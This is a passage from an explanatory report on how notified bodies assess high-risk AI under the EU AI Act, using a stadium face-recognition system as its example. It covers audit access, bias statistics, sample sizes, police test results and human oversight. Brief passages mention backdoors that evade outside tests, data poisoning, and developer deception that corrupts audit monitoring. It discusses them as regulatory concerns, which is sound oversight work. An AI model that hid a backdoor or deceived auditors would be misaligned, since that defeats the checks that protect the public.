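The order of the steps in Annex VII is harder to defend. An assessor can ask for the model's parameters only after other methods have proved insufficient, and must give reasons for the request. But a backdoor is dangerous because outside tests don't reveal it, so the assessor has no test result to cite. For resistance to attack, which Article 15 requires, a notified body would do better to argue from the start that outside tests cannot be sufficient. We don't know whether providers and courts would accept that argument.

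In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time. They deal with general-purpose models, for which time has often been the scarcest of the three. Two outside evaluators, for example, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In their view, better access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, since evaluators can repeat tests and put odd results in context. Their scale runs from querying with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. Annex VII doesn't fit neatly into any level of this scale, because the assessor gets extensive information at once and access to the model last, if at all. Annex VII also sets no time limit, so a notified body has no legal reason to hurry, whatever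 the date of the first match.

### The trade-secret objection

Providers have good reasons to guard their models. A competitor with the parameters could copy the stadium system without paying to train it, and a banned supporter with technical help could use the parameters to design a disguise. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them, and notified bodies will have competing clients. While the EU was drafting the Act, Google lobbied against direct access to source code, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

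The Act protects confidential information mainly through a legal duty of professional secrecy, which covers everything a notified body's staff learn in an assessment, except towards the authorities that supervise the body. Other industries add practical safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies negotiating a merger let a separate "clean team" study confidential files that the people making commercial decisions never see. An AI company could similarly give assessors temporary accounts in a secure room on its premises and log everything they open. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

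An assessor can also work on a model without being able to copy it. The company keeps the parameters on its servers and provides an interface through which the assessor runs any analysis they choose. However, some results reveal enough to reconstruct parts of the model, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. Brundage and colleagues say the test environment should also protect the assessor by preventing the company from watching the tests, since it could otherwise prepare for them next time.

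*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to audit a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. The provider loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a cryptographic signature that ties it to that exact model. A customer can later verify that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

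Their prototype ran three standard tests, with 500 questions each, on a small language model. It worked, but it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, which was also about 110 times faster. The model had to be compressed to fit, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on newer graphics processors to reduce the cost overhead to about fivefold. Everyone involved must still trust the hardware maker. The prototype only put questions to the model, so it did not demonstrate the deeper inspection that Casper and colleagues want.

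The objection therefore supports strict rules on how an assessor accesses the model, but it is a weak reason for examining the model last. A provider that refuses a justified request also risks being denied certification, because the notified body may certify only a system that meets the requirements and should refuse if it cannot establish this.

### How much assurance does a certificate give?

Two assessors can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show this difference. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are for developers of the most capable AI. An audit of one face-matching product would presumably cost much less.

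| Level | Duration | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Several months | Negligence; favourable results picked out by the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
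| High | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the limited level, the auditor largely believes what the company says. At the moderate level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the high level very difficult at best and the very high level infeasible.

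An Annex VII assessment probably falls between limited and moderate. On-site audits, access to data and the power to run tests suggest moderate. But the assessor doesn't routinely see the inside of the model, and the annex doesn't expressly require a check that the software at the turnstiles is the certified version. A notified body could easily add that check. The certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, which could include a digital fingerprint of the software for an inspector to compare with the copy running at the ground.

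Notified bodies can issue the same kind of certificate, valid for up to four years, after different amounts of work. One might read the stadium company's file for three weeks and accept its test reports, while another might spend four months and hire the volunteers. The Act requires the certificate and its annexes to contain all information relevant to evaluating conformity, so a notified body could use them to state which tests it ran itself, which claims it accepted without checking and whether it examined the model directly.

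## How are data quality and accuracy tested?

Articles 10 and 15 of the Act, which cover data and accuracy, set no numerical pass marks. The standards on data, bias and accuracy are still in draft, so the provider chooses its own measurements and pass marks, and the assessor judges whether they are good enough. Part of that judgement is calculating whether the test included enough people to support the provider's claim.

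### What Article 10 requires of the data

The European Commission's *Article 10* applies to the data that a provider uses to train, tune and test a system. These data must fit the system's purpose, adequately reflect the people and setting it is meant for, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Several data sets can meet these conditions together, so a set with few older faces is acceptable if another set includes enough of them. If a system involves no training, the conditions apply only to the testing data.

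An assessor can turn each condition into something to check. For the stadium system, which compares visitors' faces with photographs of banned people, the checks might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence | Possible ground for objection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A comparison of the photographs with images from the turnstile cameras | The company used only studio portraits |
| Representativeness | The share of each sex, age band and ethnic group, set against a count at the gate | People over 60 are 15% of the crowd and 4% of the data |
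| Freedom from errors | A hand check of randomly chosen labels | The same man appears under two names |
| Completeness | A list of conditions and groups with few or no images | There are no photographs in rain or after dark |
| Bias | Error rates for each group, and a record of who chose and labelled the data | Most false alerts concern one ethnic group |

Labels also count as data, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*. Labelling errors can directly distort the results of a face recognition test. If one man's photographs are labelled with two different names and the system correctly matches them, the test records a false match.

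A representative data set can still include too few people from small groups. If 2% of the crowd belong to some group, a test set of 5,000 faces in the right proportions contains only 100 of them, which is too few to measure their error rate. A provider therefore needs to over-represent small groups. Combinations of characteristics make this harder. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that a developer can balance a data set by sex and by ethnicity separately and still have a poor estimate of the error rate for black women.

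*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks into controls, which examine records and procedures, and tests, which measure the data or the system. Reviewing a log of every change to the data is a control. It might show that someone deleted 2,000 blurred photographs, but only a test could show whether most of them were of dark-skinned people.

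### Sensitive data and the new Article 4a

To calculate error rates by ethnic group, the company must know the ethnic group of the people in its test. EU data protection law forbids processing such "special categories" of data, which also include health and religion, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception for bias detection. The Digital Omnibus widened this exception and moved it to a new Article 4a.

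Providers of high-risk systems may use these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions set by the European Union:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
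- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now also use the exception. The recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a does not require these additional groups to look for bias. It applies before the high-risk requirements do, so that providers can use it to prepare for them.

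*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) provides some evidence on whether synthetic faces could replace real ones. It compared how demographic groups ranked by false match rate on each type of face. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.75 for edited images (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 for CCTV stills. Synthetic faces can therefore give an early warning of differences in false match rates between groups, but a provider would have a good argument that it needs real faces to measure those differences.

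Two of the conditions complicate outside assessment. Article 4a bars access by "other parties" with no express exception for notified bodies, although Annex VII gives those bodies full access to testing data where relevant. The cautious solution is for the provider to run the assessor's calculations and share only the totals for each group, but the assessor must then trust the provider's labels. The duty to delete those labels may also leave auditors who return in the second year unable to repeat the original test by ethnic group.

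### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct, but the Act uses the term more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the Commission's request for standards, which defines accuracy as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". They illustrate the difference with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population without finding a single case.

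Whether a system looks accurate enough depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to combine them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. Each involves a value judgement. For example, counting a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each treats them as equally bad. Weighting the missed melanoma 50 times as heavily assumes that a patient's death can be traded against clinic time at some rate.

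Combined scores make such judgements harder to see. The F1 score, for instance, merges precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds), so two systems with very different errors can have the same score. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics. It expressly requires separate figures for each group of people, but not for each metric. An assessor has good reason to want both.

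A single accuracy threshold would make little sense for a law that covers both exam grading and tumour detection. But because the law leaves the measure open, a provider can pick the one on which its system does best.

### False matches, missed matches and gaps between groups

Face recognition has two basic error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate, or miss rate, is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Both depend on the similarity threshold, so *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification, calculates them at 201 thresholds.

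Providers sometimes quote the equal error rate, the point at which the false match rate equals the miss rate. It is convenient for ranking systems but nearly useless for a stadium. Almost every comparison at the turnstile is between two different people, so a false match rate anywhere near the miss rate would produce more false alerts than the stewards could handle.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends measuring gaps between groups by applying one threshold to everyone and comparing the groups' error rates. A separate threshold for each group would require the system to guess a visitor's ethnicity first. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes how the standard condenses the differences into a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality. For two groups, the formula reduces to the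 difference between their rates divided by the sum. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for men and 3 in 100,000 for women, the coefficient is 2/4, or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if both rates were ten times as high, so an assessor should not accept the coefficient without the rates.

### Two fairness measures that can conflict

Suppose the CV screener from an earlier example receives 100 applications from people under 50 and 100 from people over 50. Fifty of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones are suitable for the job. In both groups, the screener selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

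| Applicants | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Share of the group selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% |
| Over 50 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% |

PyCon DE's *No, you can't 'eval' your way to fairness* describes two common measures of fairness, and the program meets only one of them. It exactly meets equalised odds, which requires the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each group, but badly fails demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate in each group.

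The provider cannot repair this by adjusting the program. To select 45 older applicants, it would need 21 more, and only four suitable ones are left. At least 17 of the extra people would be unsuitable, which would raise the false positive rate for older applicants from 10% to at least 31%. The general reason is short. If a share p of a group is suitable, the program selects

true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

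of that group. With equal error rates, two groups with different values of p get different selection rates, unless the true and false positive rates are identical. In that case the program selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often, and the employer might as well draw lots.

Which measure matters more depends partly on the labels. If "suitable" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers underrated older staff, the figure of 20 in 100 already reflects that bias. Equalised odds would then preserve the managers' prejudice while looking fair. For the stadium system, equal error rates seem the better choice, because an innocent visitor's risk of being stopped should not depend on their group. Demographic parity would mean flagging pensioners as often as young men, regardless of who was on the list. Article 10 prescribes neither measure, but an assessor can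 calculate both and ask the provider to justify its choice.

### How many comparisons does a test need?

If a club's system checks 40,000 visitors against a list of 500 banned people on a match day, it makes 20 million comparisons. Even a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 200 false alerts. With the stadium company's full list of 3,000 people, the number would be about 1,200.

A test can produce no false matches even when the true rate is above zero, because rare errors may not have occurred yet. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n comparisons without a false match, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with that confidence, the company needs 300,000 comparisons if there are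 no false matches, or about 474,000 if there is one.

The same rule works for labels: 300 randomly chosen labels without a mistake support the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

In the turnstile test with 200 volunteers, 20 are on a mock list. Comparing the other 180 with those 20 gives 3,600 comparisons. Even if there were no false matches, the test would show only that the false match rate is below 1 in 1,200. At that rate, the club with 500 names on its list could still get more than 16,000 false alerts in an afternoon.

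The company can get 300,000 comparisons from 776 people, because they form slightly more than 300,000 pairs. But the pairs are not independent. One man with a common sort of face might cause a dozen false matches, and a test without him would make the system look more accurate than it is. Assessors can partly allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many test sets from the same data and measuring how much the result varies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call it the most common approach in machine learning. For face comparison, the assessor should redraw people rather than pairs. If the original test contains no false matches, however, every redrawn set will also contain none, so the company has to test more people.

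A provider can also lower its false match rate by pairing people at random instead of with others of the same sex, age and ethnicity, because random pairs include easy comparisons, such as a young woman with an elderly man.

To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a test needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² comparisons between images of the same person. For a miss rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 3,000 comparisons. Each group needs that many, so a test covering every combination of two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups would need about 72,000 in total. If the company tested only 100 people in a group, the margin would be 2.7 points, too wide to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 4%. Even if all 20 volunteers on the mock list were recognised, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

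No club could run tests of this size at its turnstiles. A workable compromise is to estimate the rates on a large collection of photographs, then run a smaller live test to check whether rain, movement and bad light make those rates much worse.

### Setting a pass mark

The provider can start from the number of false alerts the club can tolerate. If the stewards can handle ten per game, the false match rate with 500 names must be no higher than 1 in 2 million. Proving that would take 6 million comparisons without a false match.

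Another useful measure is the share of alerts that are correct. If 20 banned supporters turn up and the system recognises nearly all of them but also raises 200 false alerts, about one alert in 11 is correct. Stewards who find that most alerts are wrong may start to ignore them.

Another approach is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software which replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while software that supports a family doctor may not need to. An entirely new procedure has no predecessor to compare it with, so someone has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

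The pass mark should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval rather than the measured rate. Otherwise a provider benefits from testing as little as possible, because a small test is more likely to show no errors by luck. But this stricter rule can also fail honest providers whose systems meet the standard. A system whose true false match rate is 1 in a million, ten times better than a pass mark of 1 in 100,000, has a 74% chance of getting through 300,000 comparisons without a false match. If it must do so separately for each of ten groups, its chance of passing all ten is only 5%.

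A larger test solves this problem. With a million comparisons per group, the rule can allow up to four false matches in each group, and the same system passes all ten groups about 96% of the time. A system exactly at the pass mark would still fail in any given group 97% of the time. Requirements for each group are therefore practical only for providers with a lot of data, which may favour large companies.

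The provider should choose the similarity threshold before the final test and run that test on fresh data. If it tries 50 thresholds on the test data and reports the best, the statistics above no longer hold. The pass mark also has to cover both error rates at the same threshold, because a provider could eliminate false matches by setting the threshold so high that the system recognises nobody.

### What recent tests found

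Some of the most informative public results come from British police. The AI Act does not apply to them, but it lists the kind of face recognition they use as high-risk. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The news site DIGIT reported the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database wrongly returns a match. In what the testers called a "limited set of circumstances", the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

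The Home Office, which commissioned the test, responded that it had bought a new algorithm and had it independently tested, and that police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the old algorithm's bias had been known for more than a year, and police forces had successfully argued against changing its settings to address the bias because the change produced fewer potential suspects. An assessor needs to know who can change the threshold, because the police here had an operational reason to prefer more matches and the people wrongly flagged had no say.

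Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made the results less reliable in a way that tests on clean photographs would not have revealed.

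Results for live recognition look better. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested Corsight's Apollo 4 system, and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser summarised the results for three thresholds and for watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. At the two higher thresholds, differences between groups were not statistically significant. This does not show that the system performs equally well for all groups, because a small test can miss a large difference.

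ID Tech Wire reported that in a 2023 test of the NEC facial recognition system used by British police, black people received significantly more false alerts at thresholds of 0.58 and below. There was one false alert at 0.62 and none at 0.64. The site concluded that a threshold of 0.64 eliminated any possibility of bias, but the test could not show this because, without false alerts, the testers had nothing to compare between groups. According to Biometric Update, others have disputed the Metropolitan Police's claim that the test found no significant bias.

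An operational trial can produce figures that a laboratory test cannot. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition and got one false match. If the scans were independent, the false alert rate was probably below 1 in 100,000 people scanned. The trial led directly to no arrests, but these figures alone cannot show whether the system missed wanted people or none walked past. To measure misses, the police would have to send volunteers with known faces through the station.

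Differences in error rates between demographic groups are also common beyond the police systems. On a public collection of real faces, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* found that one system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for the worst-affected ethnic group as for the least affected, and 2.5 times as high for women as for men. For seven openly available systems, the ratio between ethnic groups was 2.8 to 3.6 on photographs and slightly higher at CCTV quality. The ratio of 8.7 rose to 15.7 with a different cut-off for treating two images as duplicates. An assessor who sees only one ratio would not know how much it depends on how the data were cleaned.

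The study also examined how strong a match is as evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. When the researchers used one calibration for everybody, the ratio overstated the evidence for Indian and black faces and understated it for white ones, so the same score can be stronger evidence for one group than for another. On one set of real faces, the spread between groups was a factor of about 6 to 15, depending on the system.

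### Turning the articles into checklists

Buscemi and colleagues assigned checks to each of the Act's requirements. For fairness, they list searching for gaps in the data and calculating fairness metrics across protected groups. For accuracy, they ask whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They applied the scheme to software at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. Such a list makes testers less likely to forget a test, but it does not define what result is good enough.

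*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to assess a facial emotion recognition system with an existing catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The result was a structured evaluation but not a legal conformity assessment, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and does not follow the Act's procedures.

Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating AI Conformity*, interviewed experts, derived design principles from the interviews and built a software prototype that partly automates the assessment of fairness, explainability and performance. The prototype is also meant to help the owner of an AI system discuss the results with outsiders such as regulators. They then tried it in five focus groups. Participants in the final sessions rated the need for the design principles at 2.6 out of 3 on average, and how well the prototype fulfilled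 them at 2.3. These ratings suggest that people in the field want such a tool, but they do not show that it finds faults an assessor would otherwise miss.

### Robustness tests and their limits

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape its later behaviour. The article also requires resilience against attacks, including the poisoning of training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and the extraction of confidential information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is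 that "as resilient as possible" does not define a level of resilience that an assessor can treat as sufficient.

For ordinary faults, Buscemi and colleagues list stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, deliberate fault injection, and checks for drift, a change over time in the data the system receives. At the stadium, testers could send 5,000 people through in ten minutes, unplug a camera or smear a lens. They would then measure both error rates again and check whether the system warned the stewards or kept using bad images.

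There are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, three crowd densities and six kinds of headwear make 360 combinations. At 3,000 comparisons each, measuring the miss rate alone would take more than a million comparisons, even before dividing the results by group. Testers have to choose the combinations they expect to be worst, and they can choose wrongly.

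Resistance to attack is even harder to test, because the statistics of random sampling do not apply. The rule of 3/n assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet. A banned supporter who designs a pattern for his scarf is looking for the one input in a billion that will fool the system, and 300,000 ordinary comparisons cannot show whether it exists. The usual method is red teaming, in which skilled testers try to break the system. They may prove that it has a weakness, but failing to find one with the time and access they had does not prove that none exists.

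CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies, describes how assessors of medical software dealt with a similar problem. Under the old medical device directives, notified bodies reasoned that software cannot be tested exhaustively, so they expected manufacturers who chose to have a specimen examined to have their whole quality system assessed as well. The current regulations no longer require this for software, but according to the report, no manufacturer of software devices is known to rely on specimen examination instead.

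## How are transparency, human oversight and accountability checked?

An assessor can check accuracy by counting the system's mistakes, but the evidence for most other requirements is a document, such as a risk register, a log or a manual. Writing a good document is easier than building a good system, so the assessor has to compare the documents with what the company and its customers do.

### Risk management and technical documentation

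Article 9, as given in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns after sale, and takes measures to address them. It should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for what remains. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

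The usual evidence is a risk register. At the stadium company, the entry for false alerts might give their expected number, the people they would harm, the measure taken, how it was tested and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. A weak entry would rate misidentification as "low" without a figure and list steward training as the measure, although the company could have raised the similarity threshold. The assessor can also compare the register with the complaints log. If clubs have been reporting a problem for months and the register does not mention it, the company is not following the process in practice.

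Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges or by what measure. In practice the provider decides first, and a notified body can only assess whether the provider's reasons are convincing.

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The assessor can pick a few claims and trace them to their source. For example, if the documentation describes a test on 4,000 photographs taken under floodlights, the assessor can ask for the photographs and the software version, and ask to speak to the engineer who ran the test. Documentation is weak if it describes an outdated version of the system or repeats the Act's wording ("relevant, sufficiently representative")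 instead of giving evidence.

### Logs and instructions

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record the events needed to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. Remote biometric identification has a stricter minimum, so the stadium system must log when each use starts and ends, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

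An assessor can test the log by staging known events. Volunteers pass through the turnstiles at set times, and stewards confirm some alerts and reject others. The assessor then tries to reconstruct what happened from the log alone. The log fails if it shows an alert but not who handled it.

A log only has to record the input for searches that produced a match, so it may contain no trace of a banned supporter whom the system missed. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a visitor complains after a year, the logs needed to check what happened may no longer exist.

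Article 13 requires the instructions for use to explain to the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is, what makes it less accurate, how to interpret its output and which oversight measures it needs. A good test is to give the instructions to the people who will use the system. For example, five stewards could read them and then explain what an alert means, how often alerts are wrong and what to do in heavy rain. Instructions are weak if they claim "over 99% accuracy" without giving the threshold or lighting conditions for that figure.

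The provider must give performance figures for particular groups of people in the technical documentation, but must include them in the instructions for use only "when appropriate". An assessor may therefore know that a system is worse at recognising women while the buyer does not.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

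Deployers of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, but not for a football club. A stadium system would therefore fail if it sent each alert to a single steward, who then decided whether to stop the visitor. It would have to send each alert to two stewards, preferably without showing either one the other's answer.

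A second steward's check helps less than it seems to, because a visitor who closely resembles a banned man is likely to fool both stewards. Suppose a match produces 200 false alerts and each steward wrongly confirms 30% of them. One steward acting alone would stop 60 innocent people. If both had to confirm an alert and their mistakes were unrelated, they would stop 18 (0.3 × 0.3 × 200). Since their mistakes are likely to overlap, the real number would probably be between 18 and 60.

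### Do people catch wrong outputs?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the correct mark, which was 8 in half of the scenarios and 2 in the others. The researchers randomly attributed the wrong mark to either a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

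| Wrong mark of 5 | Average distance from the correct mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (correct mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (correct mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or about 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5). For generous marks, the difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.6 to 0.4) was too wide to rule out an effect of the same size. The effect of harsh AI marks appeared among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing such subgroups.

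The size of the remaining errors seems more important for an assessor than the effect of the label. A teacher who changed nothing would have been 3 points off. Even with the right answers in front of them, the teachers were still off by about 1.5 points or more on average, whoever had supposedly made the mistake. The task was artificial, since no pupil's future depended on it. Real marking is also more ambiguous and hurried, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or think harder for themselves.

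The European Commission (2025) ran an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow recommendations from an AI that was not designed to be fair as from one that was. A recruiter's review of the CV screener's 20 best candidates is therefore a poor substitute for testing the screener for bias.

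People can also trust a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A warning against over-reliance could lead them to give the predictions even less weight. *Human oversight of AI*, a research overview from In-Mind, reports that overseers also sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs.

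Experience does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites older flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached around 55%, even though the professional pilots had the information to catch a faulty prompt or a missed problem.

Human oversight sometimes works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite operators who took over when a self-driving car got into danger and British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

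These results suggest that an override button and a paragraph about automation bias are not enough to show effective oversight. A provider might still be able to argue otherwise under Article 14, because its only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in the Act.

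### Can an assessor certify oversight in advance?

An assessor can certify that oversight is possible under stated conditions, but not that a deployer will carry it out. The club, as the deployer, decides who holds the tablets, how long their shifts last and whether a steward who rejects many alerts gets into trouble. Article 26 obliges it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own staff.

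The assessor can still ask for better evidence than a manual. The provider could show one group of stewards pairs of photographs as alerts from the system, and another group the same pairs without any recommendation. If the group without recommendations rejects 90% of the false matches and the group with alerts rejects only 60%, the alerts are making the stewards worse at spotting false matches. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to make oversight tests mandatory. Article 14 does not expressly require such tests, but a notified body may ask for them.

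Testing whether people catch a system's errors takes many cases if the system is usually right. Suppose tumour-detection software is wrong on 2% of scans and the assessor wants to know, to within 10 percentage points, what share of those errors radiologists catch. By the usual sample-size formula, the assessor needs up to 96 wrong outputs, or about 4,800 scans at the normal error rate. Planting more errors would shorten the test, but the radiologists would soon notice that the software was unreliable and check it more carefully than they would at work.

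The results can then become conditions of use. An instruction that "a trained operator should review all alerts" is nearly worthless, because an inspector could not prove that a club had broken it. A better instruction would specify two stewards, a maximum number of alerts per hour and a short training test with a pass mark.

Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements themselves in a fundamental rights impact assessment. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems, with an exception for critical infrastructure. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but do not need its approval before they start using the system. An ordinary football club or a private employer that uses the CV screener does not have to do an assessment.

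### Who can see what

The Act gives each audience a different amount of information.

| Audience | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Technical documentation, data and, as a last resort, the model | Only for systems that need an outside assessment |
| Deployer | Instructions for use | No general right to the technical documentation or test reports |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data and logs; source code if other checks prove insufficient | Has to ask for them |
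| Affected person | Notice that the system is in use; an explanation of some decisions | No right to error rates or test results |

Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. Under Article 86, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

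A rejected job applicant would ask the employer, who knows only what the provider has passed on. She might learn that the screener gave her 61 points for experience and that the recruiter invited nobody below 70. She could not tell from this whether the screener systematically gives older applicants lower scores. An equality body has a better chance of finding out, because it can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority and, if that is not enough, ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Anyone can also complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work.

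**The EU database.** Providers must register Annex III systems before release, including those they have judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems as well. Most of the database will be open to the public in a searchable, machine-readable form, but there are three large exceptions:

- Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.
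- Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.
- Systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, such as the tumour-detection software, are not subject to this registration duty.

A supporter could look up the stadium system's provider and read the certificate, including its conclusions and any conditions. The CV screener would have an entry but no certificate.

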